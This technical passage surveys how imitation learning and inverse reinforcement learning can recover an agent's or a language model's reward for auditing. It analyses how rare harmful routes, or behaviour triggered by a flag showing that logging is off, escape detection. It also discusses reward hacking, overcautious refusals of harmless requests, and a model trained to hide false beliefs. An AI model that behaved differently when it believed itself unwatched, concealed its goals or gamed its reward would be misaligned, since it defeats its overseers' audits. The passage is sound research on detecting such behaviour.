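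Training the discriminator more slowly can have a similar effect. Without a regulariser inside the network, Orsini and colleagues got the best results when the discriminator's learning rate was at least 100 times lower than the policy's. Slowing the discriminator by updating it less often is less reliable. Doubling the number of updates helped slightly on tasks with a simulated hand, and R-AIRL uses three discriminator updates for every policy update.

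Another option is to soften the labels. *TAD* (2026), which trains a robot policy from a teacher policy's recordings, uses targets of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. An ideal discriminator's output D then stays between 0.1 and 0.9, so its logit stays between about -2.2 and 2.2. *TAD* describes its reward as measuring resemblance to the teacher, not success at the task.

All these methods can make the agent's preferences look weaker than they are. The table applies three of them to the safety-check example, with an imitator that chooses at random. The last column shows how often a new policy, trained on the frozen logit with the usual entropy bonus, would run the check.

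| Change to the discriminator | Logit gap between checking and skipping | New policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 90% |
| Targets of 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.65 | 84% |
| Training stops halfway from zero to the optimum | 1.10 | 75% |
| Slope of at most 1, with skipping coded as 0 and checking as 1 | 1.00 | 73% |

The slope limit's effect also depends on the units. If the engineer coded checking as 10 instead of 1, the same limit would allow a gap of 10 and have no effect here. In a robot's reward, a slope limit would blur a sharp boundary, such as a strict minimum distance from people, into a gradual preference.

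Despite these distortions, a regularised reward can be better than an unregularised one. In *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) limited how much information about the input reaches the discriminator's final layer. Telling two sources apart perfectly takes one bit per example, so a limit of half a bit makes perfect classification impossible. They added this bottleneck to AIRL, recovered rewards from two mazes and used those rewards to train new policies in mirror images of the mazes. The table gives average scores over five runs.

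| Method | Maze with one wall | Maze with two walls |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 | −0.2 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.1 | −0.1 |
| AIRL with bottleneck | −10.0 | 74.0 |
| AIRL with both | −9.2 | 156.5 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the simpler maze, plain AIRL sometimes overfitted to the original layout, and either the gradient penalty or the bottleneck fixed most of the problem. In the harder maze, the gradient penalty did not help on its own, but the two methods together matched the expert's performance. In these mazes, regularisation improved the recovered reward as well as training stability.

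There is less reason to expect this benefit when the discriminator relies on a shortcut. A bottleneck limits how much information the discriminator can use but still favours whatever best separates the two sources, and a difference in lighting may separate them with very little information. Żołna and colleagues argue that strong regularisation can even make the problem worse, because the shortcut is often easier to learn than the task. GAIL performed slightly better when they added spectral normalisation, but it still failed once the extra blocks were on the table.

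## Rare behaviours that the imitator drops or the data miss

Suppose an agent takes a harmless route in 98% of episodes and a harmful one in the other 2%. The probability that a sample of 100 episodes contains no harmful one is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and an auditor needs 149 episodes for a 95% chance of recording at least one. Even if the recording contains the harmful route, the imitator may never take it. Researchers call each distinct behaviour a mode, and the imitator's failure to reproduce one is called mode dropping. Dropping a rare mode hardly changes the imitator's average score, so the auditor has to look for the missing route in the recovered reward.

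### What an omission costs the imitator

Adversarial methods bring the imitator closer to the agent by reducing a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. Let p be the share of episodes in which the agent takes a given route, and q the imitator's share. The forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Forward KL, KL(p‖q), averages over the agent's behaviour p, so it is infinite if the imitator, with distribution q, never does something that the agent sometimes does. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages over the imitator's behaviour, so it heavily penalises behaviour that the agent never shows but only slightly penalises leaving out something rare. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their even mixture, m = (p + q)/2, and averages the results: ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m). With natural logarithms, it can't exceed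 ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that behavioural cloning reduces forward KL between action probabilities, AIRL reduces reverse KL, and GAIL reduces Jensen-Shannon divergence, with an entropy bonus. The table gives the penalty, in nats, for leaving out a route.

| Agent and imitator | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
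|---|---|---|---|
| Agent splits 98/2; imitator never takes the rare route | infinite | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Agent splits 98/2; imitator takes the rare route in 0.1% of episodes | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Agent splits 50/50; imitator takes only one route | infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 |

Under reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon, the penalty for dropping the 2% route is less than a thirtieth of the penalty for dropping one of two equally common routes. In practice it can be smaller still, because GAIL and AIRL compare single steps instead of whole episodes. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) proves that the divergence between steps is never larger than the divergence between episodes. If the harmful route differs from the harmless one in one step out of 100, the reverse KL penalty for dropping it falls from 0.020 to 0.0002.

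All of these measures are zero when the imitator takes each route exactly as often as the agent does. Arenz and Neumann point out that the choice of divergence therefore matters only when the imitator can't match the agent exactly, often because its policy is Gaussian, with a single peak over actions in each state. If the agent sometimes steers left around a tree and sometimes right, a single peak can't cover both actions without also covering steering into the tree. Forward KL then favours a policy spread across the middle, and reverse KL favours picking one side.

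A flexible policy can drop a mode too, because it learns only from what it tries. If the harmful route begins with five unusual actions, and the imitator takes each with probability 0.1, it completes all five about once in 100,000 attempts. The imitator therefore rarely receives the reward for the route, however highly the discriminator would score it.

### Does GAIL blend behaviours or drop them?

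Researchers disagree about what GAIL does when the demonstrations contain several modes. Ke and colleagues say in their introduction that the Jensen-Shannon divergence covers all the modes, so GAIL blends them. Later in the paper they say that it may either cover all the modes or settle on some of them, depending on the task, the demonstrations and the starting point. Ghasemipour and colleagues say that GAIL and AIRL are both more likely than behavioural cloning to settle on some of the modes.

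Ke and colleagues' evidence comes from two very small problems. In one, the expert chooses actions a and b half the time each and never chooses c. The imitator may use only three policies: always a, always b, or a blend that takes a and b with equal probability and c the rest of the time. Forward KL favours the blend because each of the other policies omits one of the expert's actions. Reverse KL rules out the blend if it ever takes c. Jensen-Shannon selected the blend in the reported comparison, but its definition implies that it does so only if the blend takes c less than half the time. The other problem is a nine-square grid with an undesirable square in the centre. The imitator went around one side under reverse KL, while the other two divergences produced an unsafe compromise.

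Ke and colleagues also tested larger simulated robots, but those runs provide little evidence about how GAIL treats several behaviours. The experts had only one mode, and the training signal included some of the true reward.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that GAIL suffers from "mode collapse", but they describe it averaging over strategies until the result matches none of them. They ran no experiment and present InfoGAIL as the remedy. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) trained GAIL on demonstrations of a car overtaking another on the left or on the right. The GAIL car did neither properly, passing on the right and then swinging suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which scores one state and action at a time and can't detect that the two halves belong to different manoeuvres. Their policy was also a Gaussian with a fixed spread, so it couldn't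 have represented a choice between left and right in a single state.

Other researchers report collapse in the usual sense. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), a survey of methods for copying motion, explains that a discriminator may treat resemblance to one example as resemblance to the whole distribution, so the imitator can repeat that example. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a failure in which all the vehicles in a traffic simulation converge on similar behaviour.

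Experiments without a discriminator suggest that the type of policy matters at least as much as the divergence. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), a deterministic policy predicted a path between the valid ones on all four synthetic tasks and never succeeded. *IMLE Policy* (2025) compared more flexible policies on a block-pushing task where one pushing direction was rare in demonstrations near the edges. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, leaned towards one mode, while a flow-matching policy averaged the modes.

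This doesn't establish a general rule about GAIL, but the outcome is easier to predict for a 98/2 split than for an even one. A single-peaked policy can't cover two distant routes without spending many episodes in between, where the agent never goes. Both reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence penalise that more than dropping the rare route. Blending the routes also tends to be visible, since the car hits the tree, whereas an imitator that has dropped the harmful route looks like a well-behaved copy.

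### What the discriminator learns about a missing route

A route that the imitator drops can still show up in the reward. If the agent takes the harmful route in 2% of episodes and the imitator takes it in 0.1%, a perfect discriminator's logit for that route is ln(0.02/0.001), or 3.0, compared with −0.02 for the harmless route. If the imitator never takes the harmful route, the logit has no upper limit. An auditor reading GAIL's reward would then see the harmful route as the agent's favourite. The reward greatly overstates the agent's preference for the route, but it reveals that the route exists.

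AIRL's reward is less informative here. When the imitator's probability of an action is zero, AIRL's ideal D is 1 whatever the value of f, so training does not determine f. When that probability is 0.1%, the correct f for choosing the harmful route is ln 0.02, or −3.9, but if f starts too high, only one imitator episode in a thousand pushes it down. In both methods, the reward the auditor reads at the missing route may be mostly the network's extrapolation from the routes the imitator does take.

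A real discriminator can also miss the route when the recording has few examples of it. Suppose that 2 of 100 recorded episodes are harmful and the auditor randomly sets 20 aside for testing. There is a 64% chance that the test set contains neither harmful episode. The auditor then can't check whether the discriminator has learned to recognise the route or has just memorised those two episodes.

Smoothing can hide the route even when the data contain many examples of it, because slope limits and softened labels restrict how far apart the discriminator's logits for the two routes can be. Ke and colleagues suggest adding random noise to both the agent's and the imitator's data. This keeps the divergence finite and may speed up training, but noise wider than the gap between the routes would make them look like one.

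Stopping the discriminator's training early has a similar effect, because rare behaviour contributes little to each update. For example, a discriminator might have a separate logit for each behaviour, all starting at zero, and be trained by plain gradient steps against an imitator that produces none of those behaviours. When the logit for a behaviour that makes up half of the agent's record reaches 1.5, the logit for the route that makes up 2% is only 0.10. Arenz and Neumann note that engineers usually give the discriminator only small updates in each round.

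### A rare aim that looks like an error

Even when the imitator matches the agent's behaviour perfectly, the learned reward can hide what the agent is trying to do. As with the agent that skipped a safety check one time in fifty, the maximum-entropy model gives the harmful route a value ln 49, or 3.9 nats, below the harmless one, so every harmful episode looks like a lapse.

Suppose a visible flag, such as a notice that logging is off, appears in 2% of episodes and triggers the harmful route every time. In 1,000 episodes, the agent sees the flag 20 times and takes the harmful route 20 times. The table shows the preference the model would infer with and without the flag as an input. Each count includes an extra half episode, a common correction that keeps the estimates finite.

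| What the reward can see | Inferred preference, in nats |
|---|---|
| Route only | 3.9 for the harmless route |
| Route and flag, when the flag is off | 7.6 for the harmless route |
| Route and flag, when the flag is on | 3.7 for the harmful route |

Suppose an agent takes a harmful route whenever a certain flag is set, which happens in 2% of episodes. If the learned reward doesn't take the flag as an input, this consistent rule looks like random variation. Collecting more episodes doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 2% rate more precise. Training doesn't reveal the problem either. If neither the imitator nor the discriminator receives the flag, the discriminator can't distinguish the agent from an imitator that takes the harmful route at random in 2% of episodes.

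If the discriminator receives the flag as input but the imitator doesn't, the pattern does enter the reward. The agent combines the flag with the harmful route in 2% of episodes and the imitator in 0.04%, so the ideal logit for the combination is 3.9. But the discriminator's accuracy is only 52%, because most episodes contain neither the flag nor the harmful route. An auditor who took accuracy near 50% to mean a good match would miss the difference.

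Giving the discriminator every feature that might be a flag creates other problems. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* warns that too few features can hide real differences and that overly complex inputs can lead to rapid overfitting. Some of the extra features will also be shortcuts. If the flag never changes during an episode, no state leads to both flagged and unflagged states, so AIRL can compare routes under the same flag setting but can't determine whether the agent prefers having the flag on.

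When the flag is unknown, the order of actions within an episode can help distinguish an aim from an error. Suppose the harmful route takes ten steps and the agent could turn back at each. If every step were an independent error with a 2% chance, the agent would complete the route about once in 10¹⁷ episodes. An agent that completes it in 2% of episodes must be making one unlikely choice at the start and then following through. AIRL's f would ideally be −3.9 for the first step and close to 0 for the other nine. An auditor who looks only at the route's total, also −3.9, would miss the follow-through. The test doesn't work if the first step commits the agent to the rest.

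### Latent codes

To separate the modes, InfoGAIL gives the imitator an extra input, a latent code drawn at random at the start of each episode. A second network predicts the code from the imitator's states and actions, and the imitator receives a bonus when the prediction is right. The imitator therefore learns to behave differently under different codes, and the demonstrations need no labels.

Li and colleagues tested this on 80 driving demonstrations of each manoeuvre, with 100 frames per demonstration and a code that took two values. On the turning task, one value corresponded to the inside lane and the other to the outside lane. On the overtaking task, the second network assigned 81.9% of the expert's states and actions to the correct side, compared with 50% for chance and 55.4% for K-means, a standard clustering method. The experiment shows that codes can separate two prominent behaviours,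 but it did not test a rare one.

The method would probably struggle if the agent took the harmful route in only 2% of episodes. It assumes that the user knows how often each code should occur, and Li and colleagues made both codes equally likely. If one code meant the harmful route, the imitator would take that route half the time, and the discriminator would penalise it. The imitator could match the 2% total by taking the route in 4% of episodes under one code and never under the other, but the code and the behaviour would then share only 0.014 nats of information, out of a possible 0.693. If the agent's harmless episodes split evenly between left and right, the bonus for shared information would be larger if the code marked that difference instead. An auditor could use 50 equally likely codes or set the two codes' probabilities to 98% and 2%, but the second option requires already knowing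 how often the harmful route occurs.

InfoGAIL's discriminator doesn't take the code as input, so it produces one reward for all the modes. The policy and the guessing network separate the modes, but an auditor who reads only the reward can't tell them apart. Triple-GAIL, another method that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review, gives the discriminator the code, but it needs demonstrations labelled by strategy, and an auditor would have to find the harmful episodes before labelling them.

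### Mixtures of policies

*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces AILBoost, which builds the imitator from many policies. It picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The discriminator compares the agent with the whole mixture, and its output becomes the reward for training the next policy. If the mixture never takes the harmful route, the reward there is very high, and a new policy can specialise in that route while the earlier policies keep their own behaviour.

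In the main experiments, each new policy entered with a weight of 5%, and the program multiplied the older weights by 0.95. Adding a policy that specialises in the harmful route would therefore raise that route's frequency from 0 to 5%. This is above the agent's 2%, but it would still lower reverse KL from 0.020 to 0.016. The new policy's weight would fall to about 2% after 18 more rounds.

The method could in principle recover a rare mode this way, but each new policy starts from the previous one, so it may never discover a route that earlier policies didn't take. Chang and colleagues evaluated AILBoost on five simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from one trained expert per task. It consistently matched the expert with a single demonstration. This is strong evidence of efficiency, but the experiments didn't test whether the mixture preserves several behaviours. Like GAIL's reward,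 AILBoost's becomes constant if the mixture matches the agent exactly.

Changing the divergence is another way to discourage omissions. Ghasemipour and colleagues derived FAIRL, a forward-KL version of AIRL whose reward is −h exp(h), where h is the logit. This reward is negative wherever the agent does something more often than the imitator. For a route that the agent takes 20 times as often, it is about −60, so an auditor who read the reward as a preference would conclude that the agent strongly dislikes the route.

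### Stratified recordings

An auditor can also stratify the recording, which means dividing episodes by circumstances, such as whether logging is on, and collecting enough in each group. If a flag showing that logging is off appears in 2% of ordinary episodes, the auditor needs about 1,500 of them to see it 30 times, but could instead switch logging off in 30 episodes. The agent then takes the harmful route in every flagged episode and in none of the others, provided that it responds to a staged flag as it does to a real one.

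However, a flexible policy can drop a behaviour even when that behaviour makes up half of its training data. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports an experiment in which a robot could turn a T-shaped block to its target by pushing it clockwise or counterclockwise. Every training batch contained both directions in equal numbers. In all ten training runs, the policy still used one direction almost exclusively, and the favoured direction varied between runs. The policy had no discriminator, so the result doesn't show what an adversarial reward would have contained.

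Stratifying also changes the frequencies from which the reward is computed. If half of the new recording is flagged, the harmful route makes up 50% of it, and a reward that doesn't take the flag as an input scores the two routes equally instead of 3.9 nats apart. The auditor should therefore compare routes within each group, or weight the episodes back to their usual frequencies. The groups also have to include the circumstance that changes the agent's behaviour. If that circumstance is a flag that never appears in the recording, the reward for flagged episodes is as undetermined as the reward for any other situation the agent never reached.

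## Reward inference applied to language models

Language models are much easier to record than robots, because anyone with access can send a prompt and store the response. Several research groups have used such recordings to infer the reward that a model learned to pursue. Most of these audits replace the adversarial game with a fixed comparison. They collect responses from a model before and after a stage of training, then fit a reward that scores the trained model's responses higher. The earlier model, called the baseline, takes the place of the imitator but stays fixed while the reward is fitted.

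Researchers use adversarial methods on language models mainly to train better ones. Fanconi and colleagues use adversarial training in R-AIRL, which learns from expert reasoning. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a policy against a judge that needs only reference answers.

### A fixed baseline instead of an imitator

Most of the audited models learned from a reward model, a network that scores responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that network is itself trained on human judgements. Training usually maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the baseline π₀. For a prompt x and a response y, the best possible policy is then

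π_E(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs gives

R(x, y)/β = log[π_E(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + log Z(x)

If training reached this optimum, the log density ratio between the trained model and its baseline determines the reward up to a scale factor and a per-prompt constant.

The fixed baseline removes some of the distortions of adversarial training. GAIL's reward flattens as the imitator improves, but here both models are fixed, so any two auditors who compare them are estimating the same ratio. No imitator is being trained, so none can oscillate or drop a rare behaviour. Treating the whole response as one action also removes reward shaping, because there is no next state. Beigi and colleagues prove that only a constant for each prompt remains unknown. An auditor can therefore compare two answers to the same prompt, but not answers to different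 prompts. Because the response is treated as one action, the auditor also can't tell which part of it earned the reward.

Overfitting, shortcuts and gaps in the recording are still possible. A fixed contrast also can't correct a shortcut once a policy starts to exploit it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* reports that a policy trained on a frozen reward, which came to write very long responses, beat the original model in 58.1% of decided comparisons, compared with 85.8% when the discriminator was continually refitted.

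Even an exact log ratio tends to be higher for longer responses. Averaged over the trained model's own text, the log ratio per token is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative and the total tends to grow with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response scores 10 and a 100-token response scores 1. *LaSeR* (2025) plots this total for 32 solutions that one reasoning model wrote to a competition problem, and it rises with length in all of them. An auditor could mistake this growth for a preference for long answers.

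The log ratio also exaggerates changes in the probability of very rare tokens. If training raises a token's probability from one in 100 million to one in a million, the log ratio is 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a token that goes from 30% to 60%. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. The rare token then scores about 0.000002 and the common one 0.31.

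The choice of texts to compare also matters. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) avoided the adversarial loop because it is unstable and takes a lot of computation. They used GPT-4 demonstrations to improve much smaller models. To keep the discriminator from classifying texts by GPT-4's style alone, they fine-tuned the small model on the demonstrations and compared its responses from before and after fine-tuning.

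Each reward was tested by using it to pick the best of several responses. The reward from the before-and-after contrast did best on both harmlessness and helpfulness, as scored by publicly available reward models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the responses it chose beat the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones in 67.7% of harmlessness comparisons and lost in 17.6%. For helpfulness, they won 93.2%. The work aimed to improve training, but the result also supports auditing a model by comparing it with an earlier version.

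### Early tests on small models

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward with maximum-margin IRL. This method looks for a reward that scores good responses well above bad ones. Their version penalises ranking a pair in the wrong order twice as heavily as it rewards ranking one in the right order. They trained only a linear layer on top of the model's frozen internal representation.

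The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. But the task was easier than a real audit because each pass of reward learning drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a labelled pool, which determined in advance that the reward would be about toxicity.

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. The table shows the estimated probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

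| Model | Before RLHF | Planted reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The result for the smaller model is encouraging. The larger one provides little evidence, because even the planted reward barely changed its behaviour.

The rewards were also ambiguous. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes and found eight that classified text about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. All eight came from the same run on the same data, so differences in human preferences can't explain the variation, although the researchers regard it as a strength and take each reward to reflect a different human preference. Some of the variation is also meaningless, since subtracting a constant turns a reward for clean text into a penalty for toxic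 text without changing any comparison between texts.

### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, address the ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards. They represent each response y by a list of features φ(y), the average of a frozen language model's internal states. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·φ(y), and the prior on each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero.

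The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the baseline. For each pair, the method models the probability that the trained model's response is the preferred one as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·Δφ))

where Δφ is the difference between the two responses' features and α is a fixed scale. Fitting the pairs gives a posterior, the updated distribution over the weights. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the starting point for the next.

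The method was tested on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, trained with a toxicity classifier to write harmless continuations of about 20 tokens. The recovered reward ranked the trained model's response above the baseline's in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the models were trained with a helpfulness reward instead, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. No reward could reach 100%, because the baseline sometimes writes the better response by chance.

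To look for shortcuts, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether the posterior was less certain about the resulting responses. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random response to an altered prompt gets a higher score than a random response to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance. The variance of the inferred reward had an AUROC of 0.86–0.88, compared with 0.63–0.71 for the average reward and 0.55–0.58 for a toxicity classifier. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data. They conclude that the method reliably flags inputs on which its reward can't be trusted.

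The correlation is less impressive than it looks. The method treats the weights as independent, so the variance of a response's reward is

Var[R(y)] = Σ σⱼ² φⱼ(y)²

where σⱼ² is the variance of weight j. The features are centred on the training average, so the variance tends to grow with distance from that average whether or not the inferred reward is right. The probe therefore detects unusual text. If a keyword appeared often in the training pairs and the reward had come to rely on it, responses containing it wouldn't be unusual and could pass.

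The retraining results are stronger evidence. Models trained on the rewards from rounds two to five became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the planted reward. The model trained on the first-round reward produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words but don't answer the prompt. Accuracy was 76.0% with a single round and 75.2% with five, so it would not have revealed this problem.

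### What a shrinking posterior shows

Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the log determinant of the posterior's covariance, which reflects the volume of plausible weights. It fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. Since accuracy hardly changed, they argue that the additional rounds made the reward more identifiable rather than just improving the fit.

But their equations guarantee that the posterior shrinks. At the optimum of their objective, the new variance of each weight satisfies

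1/σ²_new = 1/σ²_old + α² Σ E[p(1 − p)] (Δφ)²

The sum runs over the pairs in the round, and Δφ is the difference in that weight's feature. The added term can't be negative, so the variance can't increase. The term p(1 − p) is the same whichever response counts as preferred, so the posterior would shrink even if someone labelled the pairs by tossing a coin. Under Bou and colleagues' objective, only incomplete optimisation could make the posterior expand, although they suggest that expansion would reveal conflicting evidence.

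Suppose the reward has one feature, whose weight has a prior variance of 1. The auditor collects 100 pairs in which the responses differ by one unit of the feature, and α is 1. If the trained model's response has more of the feature in 90 pairs, the posterior variance is about 0.09. If it has more in 50, the variance falls further, to about 0.04, and the auditor becomes confident that the feature has no effect.

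In exact Bayesian inference, five updates on separate parts of the data give the same posterior as one update on all of it. If the single-round run used all the pairs, the gap between −196 and −897 must come from the approximation or the extra optimisation steps. If it used only a fifth of them, the five-round run's additional data could explain the gap. In either case, the gap does not show that the reward is right.

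The log determinant also makes the change look larger than it is. If the features are the full internal states of Llama-3.2-1B, there are 2,048 weights, and a drop of 701 is an average fall of about 29% in each weight's variance. Models with more weights also tend to get lower log determinants. Llama-3.1-8B scored −1,285, which Bou and colleagues take as a sign that its reward is easier to identify, but it has twice as many weights, so its posterior is wider per weight.

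A posterior can also narrow around the wrong reward. The planted reward was a neural toxicity classifier, and a weighted sum of another model's features may be unable to reproduce it. More pairs would then make the auditor more certain of the best available approximation, even if that approximation was poor. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward is restrictive for complex behaviour. Their reward also ignores the prompt, so it can't represent a model that gives a particular answer only when the prompt shows that nobody is watching.

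### Learning from misclassified pairs

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on difficult pairs. Their method, failure-aware IRL, treats a pair as a failure if the current reward ranks it wrongly or gives the two responses nearly equal scores. One version also uses toxicity labels to find mistakes. A second component of the reward trains only on the failures, with a stricter requirement for separating the two responses. The extra loss starts with a weight of 10, which decreases during training. The version without labels starts by treating 20% of the pairs as failures and reduces this share to zero over 100 rounds.

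Patel and colleagues planted a toxicity reward and compared the method with ordinary maximum-margin and maximum-entropy IRL, using 20,000 pairs for each model. The table gives the results for Pythia-410M. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged. STARC measures how far the inferred reward is from the planted one, ignoring differences in scale and offset, so lower is better.

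| Method | F1 | AUROC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware maximum margin, with labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, with labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware maximum margin, no labels | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, no labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

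According to the paper's text, the version without labels had the lowest STARC distance from the planted reward, but the paper's table shows it had the highest, even though it classified text best. If the scores were normally distributed, the maximum-entropy distances of 0.709 and 0.822 would correspond to correlations of about 0.75 and 0.66 with the planted reward. The result without labels matters for audits because an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no labels for it.

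Retraining gave a more favourable result. A model trained on a failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the planted reward. Patel and colleagues also prove that stricter requirements on failures leave fewer possible rewards, but the theorem doesn't show that the true reward is among those that remain.

Suppose 30% of the baseline's responses are toxic and 6% of the trained model's are. In 4.2% of pairs, the trained model's response will be toxic and the baseline's clean, yet the method counts the toxic one as preferred. A correct reward scores the clean response higher, so the method treats these pairs as failures and gives them extra weight. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion can treat ambiguity as error. They also found that failure-aware IRL did no better than the standard methods, and sometimes slightly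 worse, when few pairs contrasted a toxic response with a clean one.

### Splitting the reward into features

IR³, by Beigi and colleagues, replaces the linear reward with a network of about 98 million parameters that also takes the prompt as input. For each prompt, the network sees one response from the trained model and four from the baseline, and learns to pick out the trained model's. The loss is

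−log [exp R(x, y⁺) / (exp R(x, y⁺) + Σ exp R(x, yⱼ⁻))]

where y⁺ is the trained model's response and the yⱼ⁻ are the baseline's. With unlimited data, the best R is the log ratio plus a constant for each prompt. If the two models behave identically, the network can only guess, and the loss stays at ln 5, or 1.61.

Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models and compared the recovered rewards with the originals. They report a correlation of at least 0.89 in every case in their introduction, but rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89 in their results table. The match is still close, with the top tenth of responses under the recovered and original rewards overlapping by 89–93%. They also trained new policies on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred these policies' responses to the audited model's in 45.8–49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

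A sparse autoencoder then makes the reward easier to interpret by rewriting a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The last step of the reward network is linear, so each feature raises or lowers the score by a definite amount.

The diagnosis looks for reward hacking, earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward. It needs roughly 100 to 500 responses already known to be hacked. It flags a feature if its average contribution on these responses is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For a model with a bias towards long answers, it flagged 22 features, including restatement and unnecessary caveats. For an overcautious model, it flagged 19, including refusal templates.

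The abstract reports over 90% precision in identifying hacking features, meaning that more than 90% of the flagged features would be correct. The detection table instead gives AUROCs of 0.86–0.91 for finding hacked responses, against 0.58–0.79 for simpler methods. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee high precision, because precision also depends on how common hacked responses are. A detector that catches 90% of hacked responses and wrongly flags 10% of the others has a precision of 90% if half the responses are hacked, but about 16% if only 2% are hacked.

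Evidence also suggests that the features affect behaviour rather than merely accompany the hacking. When Beigi and colleagues penalised the features in further training, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while correct refusals of harmful requests rose slightly.

The main limitation of IR³ is that it needs examples of hacked responses. These examples tell it what to look for, although Beigi and colleagues say it finds the hacking patterns without being told. They acknowledge that needing examples makes the method less useful for unanticipated hacks. It can also miss a hack that appears in most responses. For example, if a feature adds 1.0 to the reward on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and adds 1.5 on the hacked examples, it is only one standard deviation above its average, which is below the threshold for detection.

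Comparing two models can reveal some hidden goals without such examples. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models assign to possible next tokens and lists the tokens that stand out. It uses a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The list included "chocolate", and one of the false beliefs was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The results depend on the text the auditor supplies. For example, colour words, the subject of another belief, appeared when the text was Spanish or multilingual.

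### Flaws that the baseline shares

A reward based on the ratio between two models can't reveal a flaw that both have to the same degree. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters its users. The table shows the log ratio for flattering and for not flattering.

| Baseline flatters | Trained model flatters | Log ratio for flattering | Log ratio for not flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
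| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.69 | −0.56 |
| 60% | 30% | −0.69 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.79 | −0.31 |

In the first row, the model flatters in nearly a third of its responses, and the reward is neutral. In the third row, it flatters just as often, but the reward suggests an aversion to flattery. The rewards differ because the ratio measures how training changed the model's behavior rather than how the model behaves now.

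GAIL has the same blind spot once its policy perfectly matches the demonstrator's, but its reward is then visibly flat. A baseline, however, can share one flaw with the model and differ from it in other ways, so the reward still looks informative overall. In this one-step case, AIRL's ideal f would avoid the problem. It would be −1.20 for flattering and −0.36 for not flattering in every row where the model flatters 30% of the time.

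*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares the Gemma and Llama families on words about agency (such as achievement) and communion (such as relationships). It found the same difference between the families in their pretrained models, their instruction-tuned models and the reward models built on them. If an auditor used the pretrained version as the baseline, much of such a bias could cancel out because both models would share it.

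Retraining from the same baseline doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the baseline and the audited model both flatter in 30% of responses. If the reward is neutral about flattery, a new policy trained on it from the baseline will probably keep flattering at about that rate. Its behaviour will match the audited model's, so the auditor may conclude that the reward is complete.

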